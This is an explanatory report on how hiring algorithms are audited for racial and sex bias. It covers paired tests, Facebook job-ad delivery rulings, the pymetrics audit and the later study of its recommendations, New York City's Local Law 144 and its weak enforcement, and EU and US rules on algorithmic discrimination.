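An outsider without any records can create test cases. In a paired test, the auditor sends two applications that are the same except for a name that suggests a different race or sex, so a consistent difference in the replies must come from the name. Suppose an auditor sends 500 pairs. Employers call both applicants in 100 pairs and neither in 350. In 32 pairs they call only the applicant with the white-sounding name, and in 18 only the one with the Black-sounding name. Pairs with the same result for both applicants contain no information about the gap, so the test uses only the other 50:

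z = (32 − 18)/√(32 + 18) ≈ 1.98

This result is barely statistically significant. If the auditor had ignored the pairing and compared the overall callback rates of 26.4% and 23.6%, z would have been only 1.02. Pairing helps because both applications go to the same employer and face the same competition.

Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies between October 2019 and April 2021. They found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. Bommasani and colleagues know of no larger study of this general kind. Tests like this measure an employer's whole process, so they can't separate the software's effect from the recruiter's.

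Paired tests are much easier to run if the auditor can query the software directly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that it is hard to test a firm's human recruiters repeatedly but easy to test an AI system. It also argues that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That claim is too strong because the company may run a different version or threshold for its clients. Casper and colleagues also warn that developers who know the test can adjust the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

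A paired test can also miss bias that arises from differences between real applicants. If a tool marks down career breaks, and women have more of them, both applications in a pair will still have the same break and get the same score. Only data on real applicants would reveal the effect. The names used in the test can also make its results misleading, because a name may suggest class or age as well as race. Auditors therefore use many names for each group.

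### Advertisement tests

An outsider can test who hears about a job by buying advertisements for it. The campaign group Global Witness did this on Facebook in France and the Netherlands, among other countries. It advertised real vacancies with neutral pictures and wording, and targeted all adults who lived in or had recently been in the country. According to Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), Facebook's system then showed each advertisement to the people it rated most likely to click.

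In France, women made up 93% of the audience for preschool-teacher jobs and 6% of the audience for mechanic jobs, Napolitano reports. In the Netherlands, 97% of the people who saw a receptionist job were women and 79% of those who saw a chef's job were men, according to Ekklesia. In an earlier British test by Global Witness, the audience was 96% male for mechanic jobs and 95% female for nursery-nurse jobs.

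In *Automated discrimination*, an earlier test of six job advertisements in five European countries, AlgorithmWatch did not expect men and women to see the advertisements in equal numbers. More women than men may be online, for example, or other advertisers may pay more to reach women. But those factors would shift the audiences of both French advertisements in the same direction, so the difference between them, 93% female for one and 6% for the other, must have something to do with the jobs.

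A skew by sex in who sees a job ad could still reflect who is qualified. An auditor can control for this by advertising two jobs that need the same qualifications but currently employ different proportions of men and women. If the proportions of men and women who see the two ads still differ, qualifications can't be the reason. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) controlled for qualifications and found a skew by sex on Facebook that they could not justify, but none on LinkedIn. This suggests that advertising jobs online doesn't inevitably produce such a skew.

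### The Dutch and French rulings

Global Witness and women's rights groups from the two countries took its test results to equality bodies. On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm indirectly discriminated by sex, meaning that an apparently neutral practice put one sex at a particular disadvantage. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that the test results were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. Meta acknowledged that a user's sex could be one of the algorithm's inputs. The institute held that the company should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm.

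The ruling isn't binding, but a court would have to consider it if the case went further, according to Dotto in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The complainants had also reported differences between age groups, but the institute did not find discrimination by age. Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* reports that Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

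France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, also found indirect discrimination by sex in a decision of October 10, 2025, and gave Meta three months to correct it. Meta publicly rejected the decision that November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The company had told the watchdog that its algorithms try to reach the people most interested in an advertisement, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one.

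Meta's argument has some merit for advertisers. If few women click on mechanic jobs, an employer who pays for clicks would get fewer of them from a balanced audience. But anyone can choose to buy a sports magazine, while a woman who wants to be a mechanic doesn't know that Facebook has shown the vacancy to men instead. The algorithm also learns from earlier clicks, so it may treat her as uninterested because few other women clicked on similar ads.

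The Dutch reasoning about the burden of proof matters more to auditors than this dispute. Global Witness never saw the model or its training data, but its results from outside were enough to shift the burden to Meta, which had internal data it could have used to show that the algorithm did not discriminate. If other equality bodies and courts follow the same reasoning, companies will gain less by refusing access.

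### Auditing a language model

An employer might replace the warehouse tool with a language model that reads résumés and decides whom to interview. The auditor can still calculate impact ratios from its decisions and run paired tests by swapping names. But the model may answer the same question differently each time, because it usually picks its words partly at random.

Suppose a system recommends an interview for a particular résumé in 70% of runs with one name and 60% with another. If the auditor runs each version once, there is a 28% chance that only the favoured name gets the interview and an 18% chance that only the other one does. A single pair therefore provides almost no evidence about the gap. A measured gap of 10 points would not be significant with 100 runs of each version (z ≈ 1.5), but it would be with 400 (z ≈ 3.0).

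Those 800 runs would show how the model treats one résumé, which may be unusual. An auditor with a fixed budget should usually test many résumés a few times each, and should use the number of résumés, not runs, as the sample size when estimating how much of the result could be due to chance. Lowering the model's randomness setting so that its answers hardly vary would make the test easier to repeat, but the test would measure the wrong thing if the employer uses a different setting.

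The wording of the prompt can change an audit's results by more than chance would. An audit with a bare prompt would have missed most of the bias that Karvonen and Marks found once they added a real company's details. The auditor needs the employer's own prompt, including the job description and any limit on how many applicants may pass, and should then try reasonable variations. It is better to report the range of results than just the average, since the employer will use one prompt, and its result may differ from the average. Dialect bias needs a separate test because swapping names does not reveal it.

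An audit of a language model also goes out of date quickly. The provider may update the model without changing its name, and the employer may edit the prompt. The report should therefore record the exact version, prompt, settings and date. The employer can keep a fixed set of test résumés and rerun it after every change. Some of the résumés should stay secret, because a provider could train a model on published ones and improve its score without making it fairer. If the provider withdraws the old version, nobody can repeat the original audit, so the auditor should save the model's answers as well as the totals.

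## Why can a system pass an audit and still treat groups unequally?

The hiring vendor pymetrics tested its models for adverse impact before release, said it withheld any that failed, and let outside researchers inspect its code, which passed their audit in 2020. Yet a later study of its recommendations from 2018 to 2022 found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten of the positions with enough data to test. Both results can be correct because the audit and the study looked at different people and grouped the results differently.

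### What the pymetrics auditors checked

Each model learned to distinguish a client's high-performing employees from other players. To test it for adverse impact, pymetrics used the game records of a separate "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each protected group. Staff searched for a combination of game features that predicted well and kept the impact ratio in the bias group above 0.8.

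For *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) examined the working files for seven completed pymetrics models and the full data for one. They found that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and did not use race or sex as inputs. Pymetrics paid the auditors' university before seeing any findings, and the auditors kept final say over what they published. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the paper, though it states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

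The auditors agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or to test combinations of race and sex. They also did not check the company's yearly tests on real applicants. Those tests matter because the models had passed their test on the bias group, whose members had mostly applied for other jobs. Suppose a model recommends 50% of group A and 45% of group B in the bias group, a ratio of 0.9. If the model rewards risk-taking, and the members of B who apply for this job play more cautiously than those in the bias group, it might recommend only 35% of them. If it still recommended 50% of A, the ratio for real applicants would be 0.7. Wilson and colleagues raised this problem but relied on the company's assurance that it retested models in use and replaced any that failed.

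A pass also depends on the cut-off score. The one model with full data passed at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, so an employer who interviewed only the top 10% of applicants (a cut-off at the 90th percentile) could not rely on the result.

### How averaging hides disparities

Bommasani and colleagues analysed what the models recommended for real applicants: about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. They first pooled all the positions and then tested each one separately, correcting for the number of tests:

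| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 58.3% | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate | – | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 4 of 877 (0.46%) | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 47 of 883 (5.32%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 0.82% | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 1.09% | 30.70% | 18.53% |

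The pooled ratios pass easily, as they did in the vendor's earlier analysis. But the gaps were large in the 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 of 39,986 applications, or 29%. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 25%.

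Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the study's authors, explains the contrast with a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs. With invented numbers:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 100 of 200 (50%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 0.63 |
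| Finance | 160 of 200 (80%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.63 |
| Both together | 260 of 400 (65%) | 260 of 400 (65%) | 1.00 |

A system can fail the four-fifths rule badly in every job yet have a perfect average if disparities in opposite directions cancel out. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, says in an interview that this is roughly the pattern they found (Smith, 2026, *Q&A*). But only four positions in the results table showed adverse impact against white applicants, which suggests otherwise. Smaller gaps in Black applicants' favour may have offset some of the disparity, but averaging it with positions that had little disparity probably hid more of it. Suppose ten positions each draw the same number of applicants from both groups. The system recommends 60% of white and 57% of Black applicants for nine of them, and 60% and 30% for the tenth. The pooled rates are 60% and 54.3%, a ratio of about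 0.9, which passes the four-fifths rule even though the tenth position fails it.

Pooling results across jobs can even reverse a disparity if the groups tend to apply for different jobs. Suppose a system recommends 80% of white and 60% of Black applicants for one job, and 40% and 30% for a more selective one. The Black recommendation rate is 0.75 times the white rate for both jobs. If 300 of 400 Black applicants choose the first job and 300 of 400 white applicants choose the second, the pooled rates are 52.5% for Black applicants and 50% for white applicants, even though Black applicants have the lower rate for each job.

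Grouping similar jobs can still hide adverse impact in individual positions. Across computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the limit, but 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact. American guidance applies the rule to each job, so pooling data from a vendor's clients is hard to justify. However, Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York City's instructions for bias audits appear to involve merging data from many employers.

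Testing race and sex separately hides further disparities. Of the applications from Black women, 44% went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, compared with 26% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the increase comes from a stricter test, which compares each combination of race and sex with the most successful combination. The auditors had agreed to leave out these combinations because the regulator's rules did not cover them.

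### How far the hiring study goes

Fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test for adverse impact against Black applicants, partly because about 60% of applicants did not report their race. The true number of affected positions is therefore probably higher than the number found, but the percentage could be higher or lower if the untested positions differ from the tested ones.

The study also did not test whether the scores predict job performance. If they do, some of the gaps may reflect differences that matter for the job, and an employer might be able to defend them in court. Otherwise, the models rejected applicants for no good reason. American law may not apply to many of the positions, since 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country and 54% gave none. The study covered a single vendor, pymetrics, which uses games, so tools that read résumés may produce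 larger or smaller gaps. Its owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The study also has no causal evidence for why the gaps arose, though Bana offers two plausible explanations. She guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, one game measures risk tolerance by having players inflate balloons, and someone who grew up poor may have learned to take fewer risks. She adds that the clients' current employees, whose traits the models learned to look for, were probably not very diverse.

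### Rejection by every employer

An audit that tests each position separately cannot show what happens to people who apply for several. For many applicants, the models for different positions used the same evidence, because pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days. A few models, 42 in all, even served more than one employer. Bommasani and colleagues therefore measured how often the models rejected someone for every position they applied for, which they call systemic rejection. This happened to 10% of people who made four applications and 4% of those who made ten, though only 522 people made ten.

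Even if employers decide independently, some people will be rejected from every position by chance. If each of four positions turns down 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, the chance of four rejections is 0.418⁴, or about 3%. The researchers calculated the rate expected by chance more exactly, using the rejection rates at the positions people chose. Systemic rejection exceeded that rate for every number of applications.

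Bommasani and colleagues then made the same comparison with Kline and colleagues' 83,000 invented applications to large American companies. Those companies called back only about a quarter of applicants, so repeated rejection was common, but no more common than chance would predict. Among invented applicants with four applications, 29% got no callback, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess repeated rejection in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

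The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Any competent employer will reject weaker applicants more often. If four employers decided separately, but each rejected 70% of weaker applicants and 14% of stronger ones, with equal numbers of both, the average rejection rate would be 42%, and all four would still reject 12% of applicants. So the 10% in the pymetrics data could arise without a shared vendor. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that this finding is limited because they have no independent measure of applicants' quality, though this does not affect their results on adverse impact.

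A simulation also tested whether applying more widely would help. The vendor scored 939 real applicants with 495 models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But people do not apply everywhere. When the simulation limited applicants to positions linked to their own through shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

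*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that sharing an algorithm is not wrong merely because some people are then rejected by every employer. The paper responds to earlier theoretical work and came out shortly before the hiring study. Suppose two firms each have one job, and both rank Asha first, Ben second and Carla third. The first firm hires Asha, and the second hires Ben, whom the first had turned down, so Carla is left without a job. If the second firm used its own algorithm and preferred Carla, Ben would be left without one instead. With a fixed number of jobs, sharing an algorithm changes who goes without work, but not how many people do.

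Hedden and Raghavan give a similar answer to the worry that a shared algorithm could shut out a whole social group. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, sharing one is worse, because separate algorithms might disfavour different groups. If no algorithm is that extreme, a shared one cannot exclude an entire group, but separate ones could do so through an unlucky combination of rankings. They do accept the objection that several independent judgements may together identify better candidates than a single one.

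Their argument refutes the claim that shared algorithms must put more people out of work. It is less convincing about the harm to a capable applicant who scores poorly on the games. Separate assessments would give that person a fresh chance at the next employer, and someone else getting the job does little to make up for losing that chance. The argument also doesn't address the racial disparities, which are unequal selection rates within individual positions, whether or not other employers use the same vendor.

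### Accepting the wrong objective

An auditor can test a system thoroughly and still accept a bad choice of outcome. Someone who checked the American health-care algorithm's scores against patients' costs would have found it nearly calibrated, but missed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Ragnedda and Ruiu use the term "bias laundering" for the wider danger that an institution decides what to predict, an auditor confirms that the system predicts it equally well for each group, and the audit lends authority to the original decision. They want auditors to record who chose the objective, which alternatives that person considered and why the chosen measure represents the real goal.

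One weakness of the pymetrics audit was that it did not assess whether the company's models predict good work. The models were built to identify people whose gameplay resembled that of a client's best employees. Wilson and colleagues, who are computer scientists, considered it beyond their expertise to judge whether that resemblance predicts performance, and the company showed them its own validation results only in confidence.

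Equal selection rates can also hide unequal accuracy. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in each group are qualified, and a tool recommends 50 people from each. In group A, 40 of the people it recommends are qualified, but in group B only 25 are, the number expected from random selection. The selection rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.0, yet a qualified person has an 80% chance of being recommended in group A and a 50% chance in group B.

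To test a hiring system's objective itself, which an audit of selection rates cannot do, an employer needs to know how rejected applicants would have performed. Bana suggests letting a random sample of applicants past the first stage and seeing how they do, though this requires some extra interviews.

### Tuning or swapping the system

A vendor could give auditors a less biased version of its system than the one its clients use. Wilson and colleagues looked for ways around the checks at pymetrics. They manipulated the employee data, as a dishonest client might, but the software either corrected the resulting model or blocked it. But the software did not stop the company's own data scientists from skipping the tests and uploading a model directly. The safeguards against that were a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

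The auditors thought this reasonable. They also watched a member of staff build and release a model, to confirm that the process matched the files they had received. But they assumed that the company was acting in good faith, and a company that wanted to deceive them could have prepared the demonstration too. Decision logs would allow a stronger check, because a pymetrics model always gives the same game record the same score. An auditor could run a sample of past applications through the audited model, compare the results with what employers received, and ask the company to explain any mismatch.

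Tuning can also happen without intent to deceive. At pymetrics, staff used the bias group both to search for a fair model and to confirm that the chosen model was fair, so some models may have passed partly by luck. The effect was probably small, because with about 2,000 people from each of five racial groups, chance would typically move a ratio near 0.8 by only about 0.03. That is far too little to explain the gaps in the positions with adverse impact.

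It is hard to know how often vendors deceive auditors, because a successful swap leaves little trace. The incentives are still a concern, since a vendor gains from a pass and often pays for the audit. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early hiring audits and these incentives, and concluded that auditing alone will not produce accountability.

### How people use the advice

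A recruiter can turn even-handed advice into unequal decisions. Suppose a tool recommends 100 of 200 applicants in each group, and recruiters follow it more closely for one group than for the other:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, and invited to interview | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Not recommended, but invited anyway | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| All invitations | 120 of 200 (60%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |

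The tool's impact ratio is 1.0 and the employer's is 0.75. Most of the gap comes from the second row, where recruiters more often give applicants from group A the benefit of the doubt.

Recruiters can depart from a ranking when there are few enough applications to read. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research in which applicants ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. That figure doesn't show whether people depart from a ranking more for some groups than for others, and the evidence on this is mixed. Some studies that Bommasani and colleagues cite found that following an algorithm's advice brought in better or less traditional candidates, while another found that people who used such advice discriminated more than people who decided alone. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which compares how fairly humans, AI and the two together match men's and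 women's CVs to jobs, describes such comparisons as scarce.

People who use a biased tool can also fail to correct for it. Participants in the simulated hiring experiment described earlier mostly followed biased advice, and doctors who used the health-care algorithm did little to offset its bias.

An auditor can separate the two effects by comparing invitation rates for recommended and rejected applicants in each group, as in the table. This comparison requires the employer's records as well as the vendor's. The pymetrics data end with the recommendation, so it is unknown whether recruiters at the 156 employers narrowed or widened the racial gaps.

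## What do laws require, and are the requirements enforced?

Most employers can choose whether to test a hiring tool or compare its advice with their recruiters' decisions. New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023, long enough to see how employers and the city have responded.

### New York City's audit law

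The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking, for decisions about hiring or promotion in the city. It applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 60% of the weight in its decisions therefore needs an audit, while an employer that uses the same tool but gives the score 30% and an interview 70% does not need one.

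New York City's AI hiring law requires covered employers to have an independent auditor calculate their tool's selection or scoring rates and impact ratios every year, by sex and by race or ethnicity. Employers must also post a summary on their website and notify candidates that they use the tool (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). According to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), the audit must also cover combinations of race and sex, and fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The notice must tell candidates they can ask for another selection process, but the employer need not offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

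Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Two of the more specific rules can hide disparities. Employers may pool their data with that of a vendor's other clients, which can conceal gaps in individual positions. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Results for small groups are unreliable, but this rule is based on a group's share of the data rather than its size, so an auditor may omit a group of 190 among 10,000 applicants but must include a group of 11 among 500. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, a fifth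 of the impact ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

### How many employers complied?

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

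The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tools were not covered. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot check this, because whether the law applies depends on how much weight an employer's recruiters give the score. A missing audit therefore doesn't show whether the employer should have had one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

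Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

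An employer with a bad audit result has a reason to hide it. If a missing audit counts as one violation, the penalty is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Posting the audit gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit that could cost far more. A law that required a minimum ratio, or protected employers who published a bad result and fixed the tool, would change that incentive. Under the current law, the published ratios are poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

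The law may still have changed some behaviour. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, but nobody knows whether its recruiters make fairer decisions than the tools did.

### The state's audit of the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that the department lacked expertise in AI and discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for it (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said it had received few complaints.

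The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper reports that state auditors tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers are complying, especially since most applicants can't tell whether an employer used a covered tool.

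The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. One company could account for several of these violations. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. Neither review looked for employers that should have published an audit and didn't, which is probably the larger problem.

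Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had identified. The department said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for any. The recommendations it accepted will mostly help it deal with cases that someone else brings.

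The department has had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, since Zohran Mamdani became mayor. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a tougher approach to companies in general, which may or may not extend to hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

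### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on the companies that develop AI systems, called providers, rather than on the employers or banks that use them. The systems it treats as high-risk include those used to analyse CVs, mark exams or assess loan applications. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to examine their training and test data for bias that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must then take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. The Act covers bias more broadly than New York's law, which is limited to unequal selection rates by race and sex.

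The Act's high-risk rules are not yet binding. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but Euronews (2025) reported that the European Commission had proposed a delay. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postpones them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states had not set up authorities to enforce the rules.

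Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling more copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. It is unclear how the exemption would work for a vendor like pymetrics, which trained a new model for each client.

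### Using sensitive data to find bias

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include race, religion and health but not sex or age. This makes it harder to test for racial bias than for sex bias. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extends this permission to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, but does not require them to test for bias.

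An organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit access to the data, record why it needs it, withhold it from other parties and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies asked in January 2026 for this permission to cover only strictly necessary uses. The final text includes that limit.

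Two of these conditions could hinder good audits. If no other party may access the data, an outside auditor may have to send the company tests to run, as reporters did in Amsterdam. And a company that deletes the data after one correction will need to collect it again to find out whether the correction still works or has failed, as Amsterdam's did in the pilot.

### A standard for measuring bias

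The Act does not specify which fairness criterion a system must meet or how large a gap is acceptable. It leaves much of this detail to Europe's standards bodies, according to the article *Standardised bias?*. Their draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, covers bias in data and bias from design choices, according to its entry at the German standards institute DIN, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The draft opened for public comment in October 2026.

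Napolitano describes what the draft would require. The provider identifies the groups at risk, starting with the grounds of discrimination listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. These groups go into a "bias profile", along with the measure and tolerance that the provider sets for each risk before testing, and the profile forms part of the system's technical documentation. For a warehouse hiring tool, one entry might look like this:

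| Part of the profile | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk | The tool overlooks qualified women |
| Measure | Difference between men's and women's true positive rates |
| Reason for the choice | A qualified applicant who is overlooked loses the chance of a job |
| Tolerance, fixed in advance | 5 percentage points |
| Test result | Gap of 3 points, with a standard error of 2 |

The tool in the table seems to pass, but the draft requires providers to show that a system is acceptable, not presume it. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about −1 to 7 points, so the test does not rule out a gap above 5 points. If the final standard requires providers to rule out such a gap with that confidence, this provider will need more data or a better tool.

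A provider that has to fix its tolerance first can still choose a generous one, such as 15 points. Somebody has to review the justification, but Napolitano points out that most providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves, and that only they and the authorities, not rejected applicants, will see the bias profile. The draft also requires tests of a system's data and output but only recommends tests of its real-world outcomes, so a provider could comply without learning how recruiters use the system's advice.

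Equality bodies will have somewhat better access. Under the amended Act, they can obtain documentation they need for their work through the authority that supervises the system. The Dutch and French bodies that ruled against Facebook's job advertisements had to rely largely on external tests.

### Disparate impact in American law

Under American employment law, a practice can be illegal even if nobody meant to discriminate. This is called disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against employment discrimination, in 1991, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts. A case has up to three stages:

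1. The applicant shows that a particular practice, such as a test, has an adverse impact on a protected group.
2. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served its needs with less impact.

The last stage gives employers a reason to search among equally accurate models for one with a smaller gap. If an employer turned down such a model, an applicant could use that against the employer.

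On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It tells federal agencies to give such cases low priority. It also directs the attorney general to start repealing or amending related regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money, according to Holland & Knight's *Executive Order* (2025). The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* adds that the attorney general must examine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules.

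In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the White House argues that the doctrine treats unequal outcomes as proof of discrimination and so pushes employers to balance their results by race, and that this violates the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment. The argument has some merit. Staff at pymetrics searched for models with an impact ratio above 0.8 because American regulators use that number.

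But unequal outcomes alone do not make an employer liable, because the employer can defend a practice that the job requires. Supporters of the doctrine also argue that intent is very hard to prove, especially with software. Nothing suggests, for example, that the makers of the American health-care algorithm wanted to disadvantage Black patients. A law that covered only intentional discrimination would probably exclude nearly all the bias that auditors find in models.

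An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue under Title VII. L&E Global's *USA* (2025) also notes that the order's reach is more limited than its wording suggests. But in September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles Title VII complaints, told its staff to close any based only on disparate impact. These applicants now have to find the evidence and pay for the lawsuit themselves, or rely on state law. The change also weakens Local Law 144, which depended partly on the threat of federal action to make employers care about a bad ratio.

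### State rules and the case against Workday

Illinois has taken the opposite course from the federal government. Since January 1, 2026, its civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI that discriminates against a protected group, even unintentionally. The law also bans the use of postcodes as a proxy for protected traits and requires employers to tell employees when they use AI (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). The state postponed its detailed rules in June 2026, so it has not yet settled what the notice must contain. Illinois does not require an audit.

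Connecticut's law, which takes effect on October 1, 2027, does not require employers to test for bias. Courts may consider whether an employer did, however, which gives employers some incentive to test. Employers will have to disclose the name and purpose of any AI tool they use in employment decisions, and the data it analyses. Legislators dropped an earlier requirement to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision.

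Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 1, 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. Bias testing, or the lack of it, can count as evidence in discrimination cases. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. This may prove as useful as an audit requirement, because applicants can't show adverse impact without records of past decisions.

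Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering lending, housing and health care as well as jobs. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In August 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, to give themselves time to revise it.

These laws mostly concern employers, which often know little about how their vendors' software works. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, tests whether a vendor can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers'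 agent if they had delegated some of the task of rejecting applicants to it.

In May 2025 the judge allowed the age discrimination claim against Workday to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and neither this ruling nor the earlier one decided whether it does. A vendor that can be sued has a reason to test its models across all its clients, and the lawsuit may give applicants access to records that an outside auditor could not obtain.

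### When separate thresholds are illegal

Some of the most effective technical methods are illegal in American hiring. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to a government employment service's practice of ranking job-seekers only against others of the same race. If groups A and B in the earlier hiring example were races, an employer whose tool recommended group A at a score of 0.8 and group B at 0.4 would very probably be breaking this law, even if it aimed to equalise true positive rates.

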